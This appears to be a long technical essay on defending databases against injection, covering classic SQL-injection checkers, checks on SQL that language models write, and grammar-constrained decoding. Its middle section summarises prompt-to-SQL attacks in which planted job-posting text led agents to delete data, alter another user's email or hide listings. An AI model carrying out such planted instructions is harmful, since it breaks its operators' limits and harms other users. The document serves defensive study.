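Ray and Ligatti (2012), in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, argue that the definition produces both false accepts and false blocks. Some code, such as a function call, fits entirely under one node of the tree. Major SQL databases let queries call functions, including ones an administrator has written. Under a policy that allows function calls as input, SqlCheck would accept a call to a harmful function. This contradicts Su and Wassermann's claim that, even under the widest policy, an attacker who controls one side of a comparison can only change how many rows come back.

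A narrower policy would block the call. Ray and Ligatti reply that it is unclear how an engineer would know which symbols to allow, and that the same symbol may be acceptable in one place but not in another. Su and Wassermann had partly anticipated the second objection by describing how to give each input its own policy, using different marks for different inputs.

The false blocks happen when an input is only part of a value. Suppose a program takes a file name and an extension and joins them with a dot to search for `'report.pdf'`. Neither `report` nor `pdf` is a complete string, so SqlCheck reports an attack, even though the user supplied only data.

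Ray and Ligatti propose looking instead at how the query uses each character. A character is harmless if it is part of a closed value, meaning a fully evaluated term without variables, such as a number, a string or `TRUE`. Everything else counts as code, including operators, function names, column names and comments. An attack occurs whenever the query uses a character from an untrusted source as code. The file name passes this test, and the function call fails. Son, Shmatikov and McKinley later based the detector in *Diglossia* on this definition.

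The new definition is so strict that typing SQL into phpMyAdmin, a database administration tool built for that purpose, always counts as code injection. Ray and Ligatti accept this because they consider it subjective whether an injection is malicious.

The dispute matters less for a tool that is meant to take only plain values from an agent. If U contains only numbers and strings, SqlCheck blocks function calls too, and the two definitions differ mainly over partial values like the file extension. The tool's designer can usually avoid partial values by asking for the whole value as one argument.

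### Comparing trees, trusting characters

Buehrer and colleagues' tool, SQLGuard, compares two parse trees of each query. The program surrounds each input with a random eight-character key that changes with every query. SQLGuard parses the query once with a placeholder for each input and once with the inputs themselves. It accepts the query if the two trees have the same shape and their contents differ only at the placeholders. This adds about 3 milliseconds.

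Because SQLGuard works out the intended tree while the program runs, the template doesn't have to be fixed in advance. An email search page might add one condition for each box the user fills in, and SQLGuard will check the resulting query. But every input has to be a single value, so SQLGuard cannot support Bugzilla's saved conditions.

A user who knew the template could type text that completed it correctly, then comment out the rest of the programmer's text. Parsers normally discard comments, so the two trees would match, and the program would proceed as if the database had checked its second input when it had not. Buehrer and colleagues solved this by keeping comments in the tree.

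SqlCheck and SQLGuard can let attacks through if a programmer forgets to mark an input, because the checker then treats the user's text as the programmer's. *Using Positive Tainting and Syntax-Aware Evaluation to Counter SQL Injection Attacks* (Halfond, Orso and Manolios, 2006) presents WASP, a tool that marks trusted characters instead. It starts with the strings written into the program's source code and tracks their characters as the program cuts and joins text. It blocks any query in which a keyword or operator contains an unmarked character. If developers overlook a trusted source, WASP blocks legitimate queries, which the developers will probably notice during testing. In trials on seven applications, WASP stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate queries.

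### A grammar of approved queries

Dejector needs no marks, because it checks the finished query against a grammar of approved queries. Hansen and Patterson (2005) set out the theory behind it in *Guns and Butter*. Programmers at the time mostly validated input with regular expressions, and argued about whether to err towards security or convenience. According to one PHP textbook, rejecting one percent of valid data is far more annoying than accepting ten percent of invalid data. Hansen and Patterson reply that rejecting valid data and accepting invalid data are both errors, and that programmers were making them because regular expressions are too weak to describe nested languages like SQL. They advise parsing the whole query instead of validating only the input.

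Dejector starts from the database's full SQL grammar and a set of approved queries, and keeps only the grammar rules needed to produce those queries. If the grammar contains `A → B | C` and the approved queries only use C, the rule becomes `A → C`. If the same symbol occurs in two places and the approved queries use a different alternative in each, the new grammar has to distinguish the two places, or it would allow combinations that nobody approved. Sassaman and colleagues explain that every query the resulting grammar accepts has the same structure as an approved one, and that a single parse compares a query with all the approved queries.

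Sassaman and colleagues, who include Patterson, say that Su and Wassermann later arrived at the same construction. The two are similar, but SqlCheck tests whether the user's input has stayed within its intended part of the query, while Dejector tests whether anyone has approved a query with this structure. Dejector therefore works even if nobody knows which characters came from the user, but it would accept an input that turned one approved query into another.

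A programmer also has to choose the approved queries well. Hansen and Patterson warn that their method replaces writing regular expressions with writing restricted languages, and that a programmer can write a restricted language that fails to meet the security requirements. They add that no algorithm can detect this in general.

### Finite-state models of queries

Other researchers modelled the acceptable queries with finite automata. Their systems analyse the application's source code to work out which strings the program could send to the database. The exact set can be too complicated to handle, so the analysis widens it to a regular language, and the checker rejects any query outside that language.

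Widening can let in queries that the program could never have built from honest input. Wassermann and colleagues, who developed one such analysis, conceded this but said it did not hurt precision in practice. They had not found functions that add text to both sides of the result of a recursive call, which is how a program would produce nested brackets of unlimited depth.

Sassaman and colleagues responded by examining PostgreSQL's grammar, where they found four constructions of this kind. Two balance parentheses, and a third allows a complete `SELECT`, `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE` statement inside parentheses. The fourth is the set of rules for expressions, which refer to one another. User input usually goes in expressions. They acknowledge that the finite-state tools did well on the standard test attacks. They doubt that the tools would withstand attacks aimed at the difference between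 the model and SQL, but they do not report such an attack.

Their criticism only partly applies, because Wassermann and colleagues were describing the functions that applications use to build queries, not the grammar of SQL. A template with a fixed structure and blanks for numbers, such as the store's card query, is a regular language even though SQL is not, so a finite automaton can check it exactly. Finite-state models become unreliable when an application builds conditions with unlimited nesting, as an advanced search form might.

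### Why prepared statements became the usual remedy

A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, prevents the user's input from reaching the SQL parser at all. The program first sends the database a template with placeholders:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname = ? AND cardtype = ?
```

The database parses the query template into a tree before it receives any input, and each question mark becomes a leaf that can hold one value. The program then sends the values separately, and the database puts them in the leaves without parsing them as SQL. If a user enters `2 OR 1=1`, the database treats all of it as one value for the card type, so the input cannot change the tree.

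Prepared statements give programmers the guarantee that SQLGuard and SqlCheck were designed to provide, without requiring them to keep marks secret or maintain a second SQL grammar. Even Buehrer and colleagues, who presented SQLGuard, called prepared statements "the best solution", though they found the syntax awkward and saw a problem when the number of conditions in a query varies. Another reason to build checkers was that rewriting every query in an old application takes a lot of work.

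Placeholders can stand only for values, not for a saved condition like Bugzilla's or the name of a column to sort by. For the column, a program can compare the user's choice with a list of permitted names and insert the matching name from its own code. Class notes from the University of Maryland, also titled *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, point out that prepared statements give no protection if the programmer builds the template itself from user input.

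The online shop with the support agent could use a prepared statement for looking up orders:

```
SELECT total, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND id = ?
```

The model would supply only the order number. The shop's software would fill in the customer number from the login session, so the agent could not read another customer's order even if the model supplied that order's number.

### Languages designed to prevent injection

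Prepared statements only help programmers who use them, and carefully wording the template is no substitute. Ray and Ligatti proved that, in a simplified version of SQL, a program is open to code injection if it always copies some untrusted input into its query unexamined and produces a valid query for at least one input. In *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design*, Alata and Gimenez (2025) ask whether a different query language could remove the danger.

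The problem was introduced to the LangSec workshop with a sentence to complete, "Paris is to ___ what London is to ___." Most people would answer "France" and "England". Someone thinking like an attacker might fill the blanks with "o crowded for you, and that's" and "me", which gives "Paris is too crowded for you, and that's what London is to me." The result is grammatical English, but it doesn't complete the intended analogy.

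In their formal version, the programmer's intent for a blank is a symbol of the grammar, such as `number`, or a sequence of symbols. A template with one blank consists of a prefix p and a suffix s. For a language L, the strings that can fill the blank are

```
F = { w : p w s is in L }
```

and the strings that the programmer expects are

```
E = { w : the grammar can derive w from the intent }
```

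The template is safe, or "intent-equivalent", if the intent fits in the blank and F = E. For the card type, `2 OR 1=1` is in F but not in E, so that template is unsafe. An algorithm can decide whether a template is safe if the grammar is LR(k) (like LR(1), but with k symbols of lookahead) and the intent is a single symbol. The proof relies on Sénizergues's theorem about deterministic context-free languages, but Alata and Gimenez did not provide a practical algorithm.

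A language is "intent-secure" if every template in it is safe. Alata and Gimenez prove that no infinite regular language has this property. Any sufficiently long string in such a language has a section that can repeat, so an attacker can fill a blank with the expected text plus an extra repetition. The result also holds for larger languages that contain an infinite regular one. SQL allows any number of conditions joined by `OR`, and the attack on the card query adds another condition.

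With two or more blanks, every infinite context-free language is insecure too. One input can open a nested structure and another can close it, so the programmer's text between them becomes part of that structure. These results complicate LangSec's advice to choose the least expressive language that is sufficient for the task, because no infinite regular language is secure for templates with one blank, but some of the more expressive context-free languages are.

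A designer can secure a language against single injections by beginning and ending every grammar rule with symbols that appear nowhere else. In an ordinary list such as `1, 2, 3`, an attacker who supplies the last value can add an element by entering `3, 4`. The same list becomes `[1, [2, <3>]]` under Alata and Gimenez's pattern, and no input in place of the 3 can add an element. Comments that run to the end of the line would defeat this, because an attacker could use one to remove the programmer's closing symbols. Alata and Gimenez consider the pattern too cumbersome for mainstream languages, but suitable for small, specialised ones where security is the top priority.

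Neither of the negative results applies to finite languages, such as the one defined by the shop's refund grammar. If a program builds the refund call by inserting an order number and an amount into fixed text, no input can add another field and still produce a valid call.

### The programmer's intent

All these methods protect the structure of a query and leave the choice of values to the application. If the shop let the model fill in both blanks of its order lookup, the model could enter 18 instead of 17 as the customer number. The tree would be the same, so SqlCheck, SQLGuard and Dejector would all accept the query, and a prepared statement would run it.

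The methods also depend on the template being right. Su and Wassermann assume that the constant parts of a query express the programmer's intentions. If a programmer mistakenly writes a query that deletes a needed table, Su and Wassermann's definition does not count it as an attack, and SqlCheck lets it through. They argue that programmers rarely write formal specifications, so the code is the best available evidence of what the programmer intended. Halfond and colleagues likewise assume that developers are trustworthy, and classify a harmful query planted by a developer as a back door rather than an injection. Dejector also relies on whoever approves its queries. Ray and Ligatti avoid intent, but still need to know which characters came from a trusted source.

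The assumption that the template can be trusted was reasonable for web applications, where a programmer wrote the template and could test it before anyone used the application. It also holds for an agent's tool if a developer wrote the query and the model supplies only the values. It fails when the model writes the entire query, because then there is no trusted text to compare the input with.

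## Checking queries that a model writes in full

A shop's developers can write templates for the most common questions about orders, but customers will ask others, such as how much they spent on late orders or which order was their largest. An agent that writes its own SQL can answer questions that no developer anticipated. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) points out that running arbitrary SQL for a user would itself be an injection flaw in a traditional application. Agents, however, often need tools this open-ended.

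*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) rejects the usual defences against SQL injection because a query that the model writes in full has no template to protect. The checker's developer has to define which queries are acceptable by choosing a permitted sublanguage of SQL.

### Six checks on a query

Suppose customer 17 asks for a list of order totals, and the model writes this query:

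```
SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17 LIMIT 50
```

The shop's checker could apply six checks to the query. HeimdaLLM, an open-source library by Andrew Moffat, makes the same kinds of checks in two stages. Its grammar determines which syntax the query may use, and a validator written by the developer then examines the parse tree. HeimdaLLM's *SQL Abstract Classes* (2023) lists what the validator can restrict, including columns, joins, functions, required conditions and the number of rows.

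The checker first checks that the string is a single statement. Many database drivers accept several statements separated by semicolons, so a harmless `SELECT` could be followed by `DROP TABLE orders`. If the grammar describes exactly one query and the parser must consume the whole string, the later checks will cover everything that runs.

The statement must also be of a permitted type. For order lookups, only `SELECT` is permitted, which excludes `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `DROP`. But some forms of `SELECT` do more than read: `SELECT INTO` creates a table, and `SELECT FOR UPDATE` locks rows so that other users cannot change them. According to HeimdaLLM's *SQL*, a page about possible attacks, the library's grammar has no rules for either form, so the parser rejects both.

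Next, the checker matches every table and column name to the real schema. This limits which data the query can touch only if the checker works out what each name refers to, because a query can rename `orders` to `o`, leave out the table name, or ask for every column with `*`. HeimdaLLM refuses `*` except in `COUNT(*)`, and it adds a missing table name when the query uses only one table. Adding the name is easy to get wrong. An example in HeimdaLLM's *SQL Reconstruction* adds `users` to a query that has already renamed that table to `u`, which PostgreSQL would reject.

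Column checks have to cover the whole query, because a condition can reveal a column that the output leaves out. Suppose the shop adds a `fraud_score` column, from 0 to 100, that customers may not see. A query for customer 17's orders with `fraud_score > 50` doesn't display the score, but an order appears in the result only if its score is in the upper half of the range. Seven queries that each halve the remaining range are enough to find the exact score. So if the user may not select a column, HeimdaLLM by default also bars it from conditions, joins, grouping and sorting.

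*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) proposes a finer rule, in which the data owner marks each column as public, hidden, usable only in conditions, or usable only inside `COUNT`, `SUM` and `AVG`. A company could then allow questions about average salaries without allowing a list of salaries. However, the condition-only setting permits exactly what HeimdaLLM forbids by default, and someone who can ask repeatedly could recover the column's contents. The paper leaves attacks that use several queries out of scope.

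The fourth check compares every function call with a list of permitted functions. `SUM` is harmless, but a function that makes the database wait could tie up a connection for hours, and a `SELECT` would issue refunds if it called a stored function that does so. The list prevents side effects only if whoever wrote it knows what each function does.

The checker then looks for a condition that limits the rows to the current customer. The model's query has one, `customer_id = 17`, so it passes. This query fails, although it passes all the earlier checks:

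```
SELECT id, total FROM orders LIMIT 50
```

The number 17 must again come from the login session, not from the model. HeimdaLLM's *Validation only* shows how to do this for a rental shop. The query must contain `customer.customer_id=:customer_id`. Because `:customer_id` is a placeholder, the application can supply its value as it would for a prepared statement.

Finally, the checker requires each query to limit the number of rows it returns, though an agent can request the next rows in another query. HeimdaLLM adds a limit if the query has none and lowers one that is too high. It also removes forbidden columns from the output.

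These edits are safer than the repairs a lenient parser makes, because HeimdaLLM validates the edited query before returning it, though they may seem to break the LangSec rule against repairing bad input. The application must then run the edited version. But an edit can make the answer wrong without anyone noticing. If a customer has 120 orders and the checker cuts the list to 100, a model that adds up the order totals will report too low a sum.

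### Why the condition must govern the whole filter

It isn't enough for `customer_id = 17` to appear somewhere in the query. Suppose the customer asks which of their orders were late or cost more than 50, and the model writes this filter:

```
WHERE customer_id = 17 AND status = 'late' OR total > 50
```

SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so the filter has this structure:

```
OR
├── AND
│   ├── customer_id = 17
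│   └── status = 'late'
└── total > 50
```

The database will return every order above 50, whoever placed it. An attacker could ask for such a query, but a model could also write it by simply forgetting the parentheses. With parentheses, the customer condition applies to everything:

```
WHERE customer_id = 17 AND (status = 'late' OR total > 50)
```

```
AND
├── customer_id = 17
└── OR
    ├── status = 'late'
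    └── total > 50
```

A text search for the customer condition would accept both filters. HeimdaLLM distinguishes them by walking down the tree from the top and checking how the conditions are joined at each level. If it finds an `OR`, it abandons that branch, because a row could satisfy the filter without satisfying the required condition. Otherwise, it looks for the required condition at that level and then continues down.

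This works because a row satisfies `A AND B` only if it satisfies `A`. If there are only `AND`s between the top of the filter and `customer_id = 17`, every row that passes the filter belongs to customer 17. A checker using this method must also stop at `NOT`, since `NOT (customer_id = 17)` selects everyone else's orders.

The rule is stricter than necessary. It rejects this filter, which selects the same rows as the one with parentheses:

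```
WHERE (customer_id = 17 AND status = 'late')
   OR (customer_id = 17 AND total > 50)
```

A checker could instead test whether the whole filter implies the customer condition, but that is harder to compute and get right. A false block does little harm if the agent receives an error message and can rewrite the query.

A correct filter also protects only the part of the query that it belongs to. This query has the right condition, but its inner `SELECT` has no filter and reads the largest order in the shop:

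```
SELECT id, total, (SELECT MAX(total) FROM orders)
FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17
```

The checker therefore needs to find the condition for every use of `orders`, or forbid nested queries.

Joins between tables can also expose other people's rows. A right outer join keeps every row of the second table, including rows with no match in the first, so these rows can appear even if the customer condition is part of the join. HeimdaLLM's grammar rejects all outer joins and accepts only inner joins that match equal values. The developer lists which columns a query may join on.

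### Prompt-to-SQL attacks

Pedro and colleagues studied what happens when nothing checks the query. Many applications use LangChain or LlamaIndex, two frameworks that send a user's question to a model, run the SQL it returns, and have the model put the result into words. Pedro and colleagues built a job-listing site with each framework, using a database connection that allowed any operation, then tried seven attacks.

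With LangChain's default instructions, the model wrote whatever query the user asked for, including one that deleted a table. Pedro and colleagues then instructed it never to change data and to return only the current user's records. Attackers could still get the model to break either rule in all 20 trials. They could also plant text in a job posting for the model to read when answering someone else's question. In one such attack, the agent changed another user's email address while answering an unrelated question.

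The attacks at least partly succeeded on all five models reliable enough to run the agent, including GPT-4. Two hired security analysts then spent up to three hours on each of five open-source applications, and found at least one attack that worked on every application. One of the applications, Dataherald, had code that blocked write queries. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) notes that this prevented both direct and planted attempts to change its data.

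Pedro and colleagues built four defences into LangChain. A parser that allowed only `SELECT` stopped all four attacks that changed data. The two attacks that read other people's data got past it, because they used `SELECT` too. Query rewriting stopped those by replacing the table with a nested query containing only the permitted rows. For the shop, it would turn `SELECT total FROM orders` into this:

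```
SELECT total FROM (
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17
) AS own_orders
```

Any filter the model adds outside the parentheses can only select from customer 17's orders. This avoids the false blocks that requiring a condition causes, but the rewriter still has to find every use of the table.

The third defence was to put the user's own data in the prompt, so that answering required fewer database queries. This also stopped the two reading attacks. It restricts the model much less than rewriting does, because the model can still write a query.

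In the remaining attack, a planted job posting made the agent tell users that there were no jobs. The agent's query was legitimate, so no check on the query could have helped. The fourth defence, a second model that looked for planted instructions in the query's results, usually caught this attack. Its best version flagged 99.55% of 1,120 malicious results and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless ones. It took about 0.43 seconds per result, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for the parser.

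The models in this study are now several generations old, and newer ones may resist the same attacks better. GPT-4 was already harder to manipulate than GPT-3.5, but Pedro and colleagues don't consider that a dependable defence. The parser's results should stay valid for longer because they don't depend on the model.

### Asking a model to enforce the rules

Other researchers have trained models to recognise harmful queries. Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada (2025), in *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems*, built a dataset of more than 10,500 requests and the corresponding SQL, labelled as safe or malicious. They made many of the malicious examples by altering safe ones from existing datasets. They trained one classifier to judge the user's request and another to judge the resulting query. They report that using both classifiers improved security by 70% overall compared with a text-to-SQL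 model alone.

This rate was measured on known kinds of attack, so it doesn't provide a bound. Permissions also depend on who is asking, which a classifier can't determine from the query text alone. `SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 18` is harmless when customer 18 is asking but a privacy breach when customer 17 is.

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) tested whether models would obey permissions stated in their instructions. Each role's policy is a set of triples, each naming a table, a column and an operation. A parser extracts the triples that a query needs, and the query complies if all of them are in the role's set. The benchmark has 21,502 cases, each pairing a role with a question about one of 53 databases. The model should answer in some cases and refuse in others.

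GPT-5, from 2025, had a violation rate of 2.6% on the easiest of the three question sets and 17.8% on the hardest. A small model specialised in SQL had a rate of 65% on the middle set. Violations became more common as queries joined more tables. Even the lowest of these rates would be unacceptable if nothing else protected the data, and Fei and colleagues say enforcement should stay in the database. They measured the models' compliance because a blocked query still leaves the user without an answer.

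### What the database can enforce

A database has its own access controls, which it applies after parsing the query and working out what each name means. No clever phrasing can make the database misread its own interpretation of a query, whereas a separate checker may interpret the same query differently. The main options cover different things:

| Control | Changes to data | Tables and columns | Rows |
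|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | blocks | no limit | no limit |
| Role with specific permissions | blocks unless granted | limits | no limit |
| Row-level security | depends on the role | depends on the role | limits |
| Fixed view, with no access to the table | depends on the role | limits | limits |

A role is a named set of permissions that the database attaches to a connection. The shop could give its agent a role that can read four columns of `orders` and do nothing else. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested a read-only role in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, an earlier version of the Prompt-to-SQL study. The role stopped the same four attacks as the `SELECT`-only parser did later. However, a role that can read `orders` would still let the agent see every customer's orders.

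Row-level security closes this gap. The shop attaches a rule such as `customer_id = 17` to the table, with the number taken from the current session, and the database applies it to every query that reads the table. The earlier filter without parentheses would then return only customer 17's orders. The checker's list of permitted functions still matters, because the query must not be able to change the session's customer number.

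A view is a stored query that users can treat as a table:

```
CREATE VIEW my_orders AS
  SELECT id, total, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17
```

If the agent's role can read `my_orders` but not `orders`, no query can reach another customer's data. *PIMENTO* (2026) uses a language model to translate privacy policies written in ordinary language into views, and the database then limits each query to the data in those views. A mistranslated policy would still produce a bad view, but an attacker's prompt could not change what a query can read.

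HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* compares these options and favours two others: static analysis (HeimdaLLM's own method) and giving each user a separate copy of the database containing only their data. It advises against any option that cannot solve the whole problem alone, including restricted roles and row-level security. This seems too harsh, because these two controls complement each other, with the role limiting operations and columns and row-level security limiting rows. However, it is right to warn that row-level security is easy to misconfigure, and not every database supports it.

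The database's own controls enforce the limits in the table more reliably than an external parser does. The parser is more useful for restricting the form of a query, for example by barring outer joins or allowing salaries only inside an average. It can also return an error that helps the model correct the query before anything runs. An agent's designer can use both, with the database setting the outer limit on what any query can access.

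### Two read-only tools that allowed writes

Agents often reach databases through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents using a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL was advertised as read-only and ran each query inside a read-only transaction, which blocks changes until the transaction ends. But the server accepted several statements in one string, and Datadog Security Labs found that one statement could end the transaction and let later ones change or delete data.

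The fix was to send the query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one statement, and to close the connection after each call. A role with minimal permissions would have blocked the unauthorised changes to data, but because the server reused connections, a query could still have changed a connection's settings and disrupted later users. Anthropic had stopped maintaining the server by July 2025, but developers were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week in August.

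A PostgreSQL server from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, checked queries against a list of forbidden SQL, but the list was incomplete. According to *CVE-2026-85787* (AWS, September 4, 2026), crafted SQL could change data despite the read-only setting. A second bulletin (AWS, 2026) covers installations where the flaw was more serious because the database role was a superuser or could run programs on the database server.

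AWS fixed both problems in version 1.1.7. A grammar of permitted queries would have avoided this type of error. AWS still calls its check a blocklist, which is safe only if someone has thought of every dangerous form of query. AWS describes a role with minimal permissions as the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limits on any SQL it receives. It also warns that superusers bypass row-level security.

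### What an accepted query can still do

A query can satisfy every rule and still give the wrong answer. If customer 17 asks how much they spent last year, the checker will accept `SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17`, which adds up orders from every year, including cancelled ones. Miyamoto and colleagues enforced their column rules while the model was writing, and no query in the part of SQL they supported broke those rules. Yet on questions that the rules allowed, their largest model gave the right result only 48% of the time on one benchmark and 18% on another. That was an open model from 2024. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the column rules cannot detect the ones that remain.

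Hiding forbidden columns from the model can make wrong answers more likely. When Fei and colleagues removed those columns from the database description, most of the models they tested broke the rules less often, but GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 13% to 27%. In about two-thirds of its violations, the model should have refused but instead wrote a query that used only permitted columns and answered a slightly different question. A permission check would accept these queries, and the user might not notice that the question had changed.

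An accepted query can also be slow. Even if it returns at most 50 rows, the database may have to sort or combine millions of rows to produce them. A checker can restrict joins and nesting, but it can't be used to predict a query's running time from its text. The database can limit running time directly by stopping a query after a fixed time.

Finally, permitted queries can reveal forbidden information, especially in combination. Suppose a company allows queries for average salaries but not individual ones. If ten employees earn 40,000 on average, and the nine other than Maria earn 39,000 on average, Maria earns 400,000 − 351,000 = 49,000. Under the column rules of Miyamoto and colleagues, one query may be enough, because an average over a single person is that person's salary. A checker can reject averages over small groups, but both groups in the Maria example are nearly the whole company.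 To prevent this subtraction, the checker would have to store the earlier query and compare the two.

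## Restricting the model's output while it writes

Constrained decoding applies the grammar while the model is writing, whereas a checker that receives a finished query can only accept or reject it. At each step, software blocks every token that could not lead to a valid string, so the model cannot finish a query outside the permitted sublanguage. This saves the agent from rewriting rejected queries, but it can also make the model produce a permitted query that it would otherwise almost never generate.

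### Masking one step at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that often has more than 100,000 entries. Software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software picks a special end token.

Constrained decoding adds a parser to this loop:

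1. The model assigns a probability to every token.
2. The parser finds the tokens that keep the text completable, meaning that some continuation would turn it into a string of the language. It allows the end token only if the text is already such a string.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

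Let x be the text so far, p(t | x) the model's probability for token t, and A(x) the set of allowed tokens. The new probability q is:

```
q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Z(x)    if t is in A(x)
q(t | x) = 0                  otherwise

Z(x) = sum of p(u | x) over all tokens u in A(x)
```

Suppose the shop's grammar accepts only queries that begin with `SELECT` or `WITH` (which names an intermediate result before selecting from it). A planted instruction has told the model to delete orders, and this is its first step:

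| Token | Model's probability | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT` | 0.20 | yes | 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 |
| `WITH` | 0.05 | yes | 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20 |
| `DELETE` | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| `UPDATE` | 0.15 | no | 0 |

The model gave `DELETE` three times the probability of `SELECT`, but the grammar prevents it from writing `DELETE`. `SELECT` is still four times as likely as `WITH`, because dividing both probabilities by the same number preserves their ratio.

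### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

A parser works with grammar symbols such as `SELECT`, `customer_id` and `=`. A model's tokens are based on which characters often occur together, so they rarely line up with these symbols. The name `customer_id` may take several tokens, and the software has to allow `_id` after `customer` but not a space. A token can also end one symbol and begin the next. In the refund call, `}}` may be a single token that closes both the arguments and the call.

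A system that checks only the beginning of each token is unsound, because it can accept a long token with a valid start and an invalid end. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) found this flaw in an earlier system, as they report in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*. Allowing only tokens that stop exactly at a symbol's edge is sound, but it forces the model to write `}}` as two tokens where it would normally use one. The paper uses token healing instead. If a token runs past the end of a symbol, the software removes the token but records the characters that completed the symbol. The next token must start with those characters, so the model can choose `}}` again if the second brace is also valid.

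Speed is the other difficulty. *GRID* (2026), a system for generating SQL, points out that the obvious method parses the whole text again for every candidate token at every step. A query of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 would require 20 million parses.

If the language is regular, the software can do most of this work in advance by listing the allowed tokens for each state of a finite automaton. Context-free languages are harder because the allowed tokens can depend on the parser's whole stack. For instance, whether `}}` may follow `40` depends on how many braces are open. The stack can have infinitely many different contents, so the software can't list the allowed tokens for every stack in advance.

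How someone writes the grammar also affects speed. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars for the same language always allow the same tokens, but that the cost of finding them can differ greatly. These two grammars generate the same strings of a's and b's, except that only the first generates the empty string:

```
S → a S | b S | (nothing)

S → S S | a | b
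```

With the first grammar, the parser does a constant amount of work for each new symbol. The second grammar allows many ways to divide the same string, and if the parser tracks them all, the work for each new symbol grows with the square of the string's length. A developer can therefore speed up generation by rewriting the grammar, without changing which outputs are possible.

All these methods depend on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models can fill in tokens in any order, which leaves gaps in the unfinished text. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, observe that all the ways of filling the gaps form a regular language. Their software intersects this language with the grammar's language and rejects the latest token if the result is empty. The same operation can test a grammar against a regular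 policy. On average, generation took less than twice as long as it did without the constraint.

### From PICARD to the model providers

PICARD, which Torsten Scholak and colleagues published in 2021, parsed SQL as the model wrote it and rejected invalid candidates for the next token. Synchromesh, from 2022, also enforced typing and scoping rules, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026). However, it rechecked the entire program after each token. In 2023, Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf described the method behind Outlines, which builds a table of the tokens allowed in each state of an automaton.

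XGrammar, from 2024, made this kind of table practical for context-free grammars. It can accept or reject most tokens using only the parser's position within the current rule, so it stores those decisions in advance. It checks only the few remaining tokens against the parser's full stack.

An agent's request may offer the model hundreds of tools, and the next request may offer different ones, so preparing one large grammar in advance is slow and often wasteful. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) reuse the parts that grammars have in common and prepare other parts only when the model reaches them. They report that this is more than six times as fast as earlier engines. The open-source serving frameworks vLLM and SGLang both include XGrammar-2.

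XGrammar-2 also switches grammars during a response. The model can write free text until it produces a marker that opens a call to a particular tool. The engine then enforces the grammar for that tool's arguments and allows free text again after the call. This addresses the problem, raised in the survey, that a strict grammar can block the reasoning that leads to a correct action. However, the guarantee covers only the marked calls, so the runtime must not execute anything from the free text.

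Full programming languages have larger grammars than tool calls do. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the conditions for all tokens into one test of the parser's stack. Its method computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for complex programming languages, and up to 30 times faster for JSON that follows a schema. The model then writes almost as fast as it does without a grammar.

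Customers of the large model providers can use constrained decoding without running an engine themselves. They supply a JSON schema, which lists an object's fields and their types. In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI reported in 2024 that its new model matched complex schemas in 100% of tests, while an older model without the feature did so in less than 40%. This comparison overstates the effect of masking, because OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better. In *OpenAI structured outputs*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who explained that the first request is slow because the company converts each schema into a context-free grammar.

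As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes one form of the feature for tool calls and another for replies to users. Anthropic followed OpenAI in November 2025 with a public beta for two models, described in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. By October 2026 Anthropic's feature was generally available on 17 models. It also has one mode for JSON replies and another for tool calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that the tool-call mode guarantees inputs that match the schema. Both companies support only part of the JSON Schema standard. Commercial providers also let developers restrict output to a context-free grammar, as Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev note. A developer could use such a grammar to limit a model to a permitted subset of SQL.

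A schema for the shop's refund tool can require whole numbers for `order_id` and `amount`. It can also list a field's permitted values. If the shop's software writes a new schema for each conversation and lists only customer 17's order numbers, the model cannot name anyone else's order.

### What a finished output guarantees

Alpay and Senturk prove that every output the model finishes under the mask belongs to the language. The mask allows a token only if the resulting text can still be completed into a string of the language, and it allows the end token only when the text is already such a string. The proof doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so prompt injection cannot break the guarantee.

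*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the engine must be exact. A bug in the engine can let an invalid token through, which is one reason to check the finished text separately before it runs.

The theorem does not guarantee that the model will finish. In the small SQL grammar that ends in `number`, every number can take another digit, so a model could write digits forever without breaking a rule. Sanders said that failures with structured outputs were "rarer but more catastrophic" because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. In practice, the software stops the model at a token limit.

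An unfinished output can be dangerous if the runtime treats it as finished. Suppose the grammar accepts only queries that end in `WHERE customer_id = 17`, and the model reaches its limit just before `WHERE`:

```
SELECT total FROM orders
```

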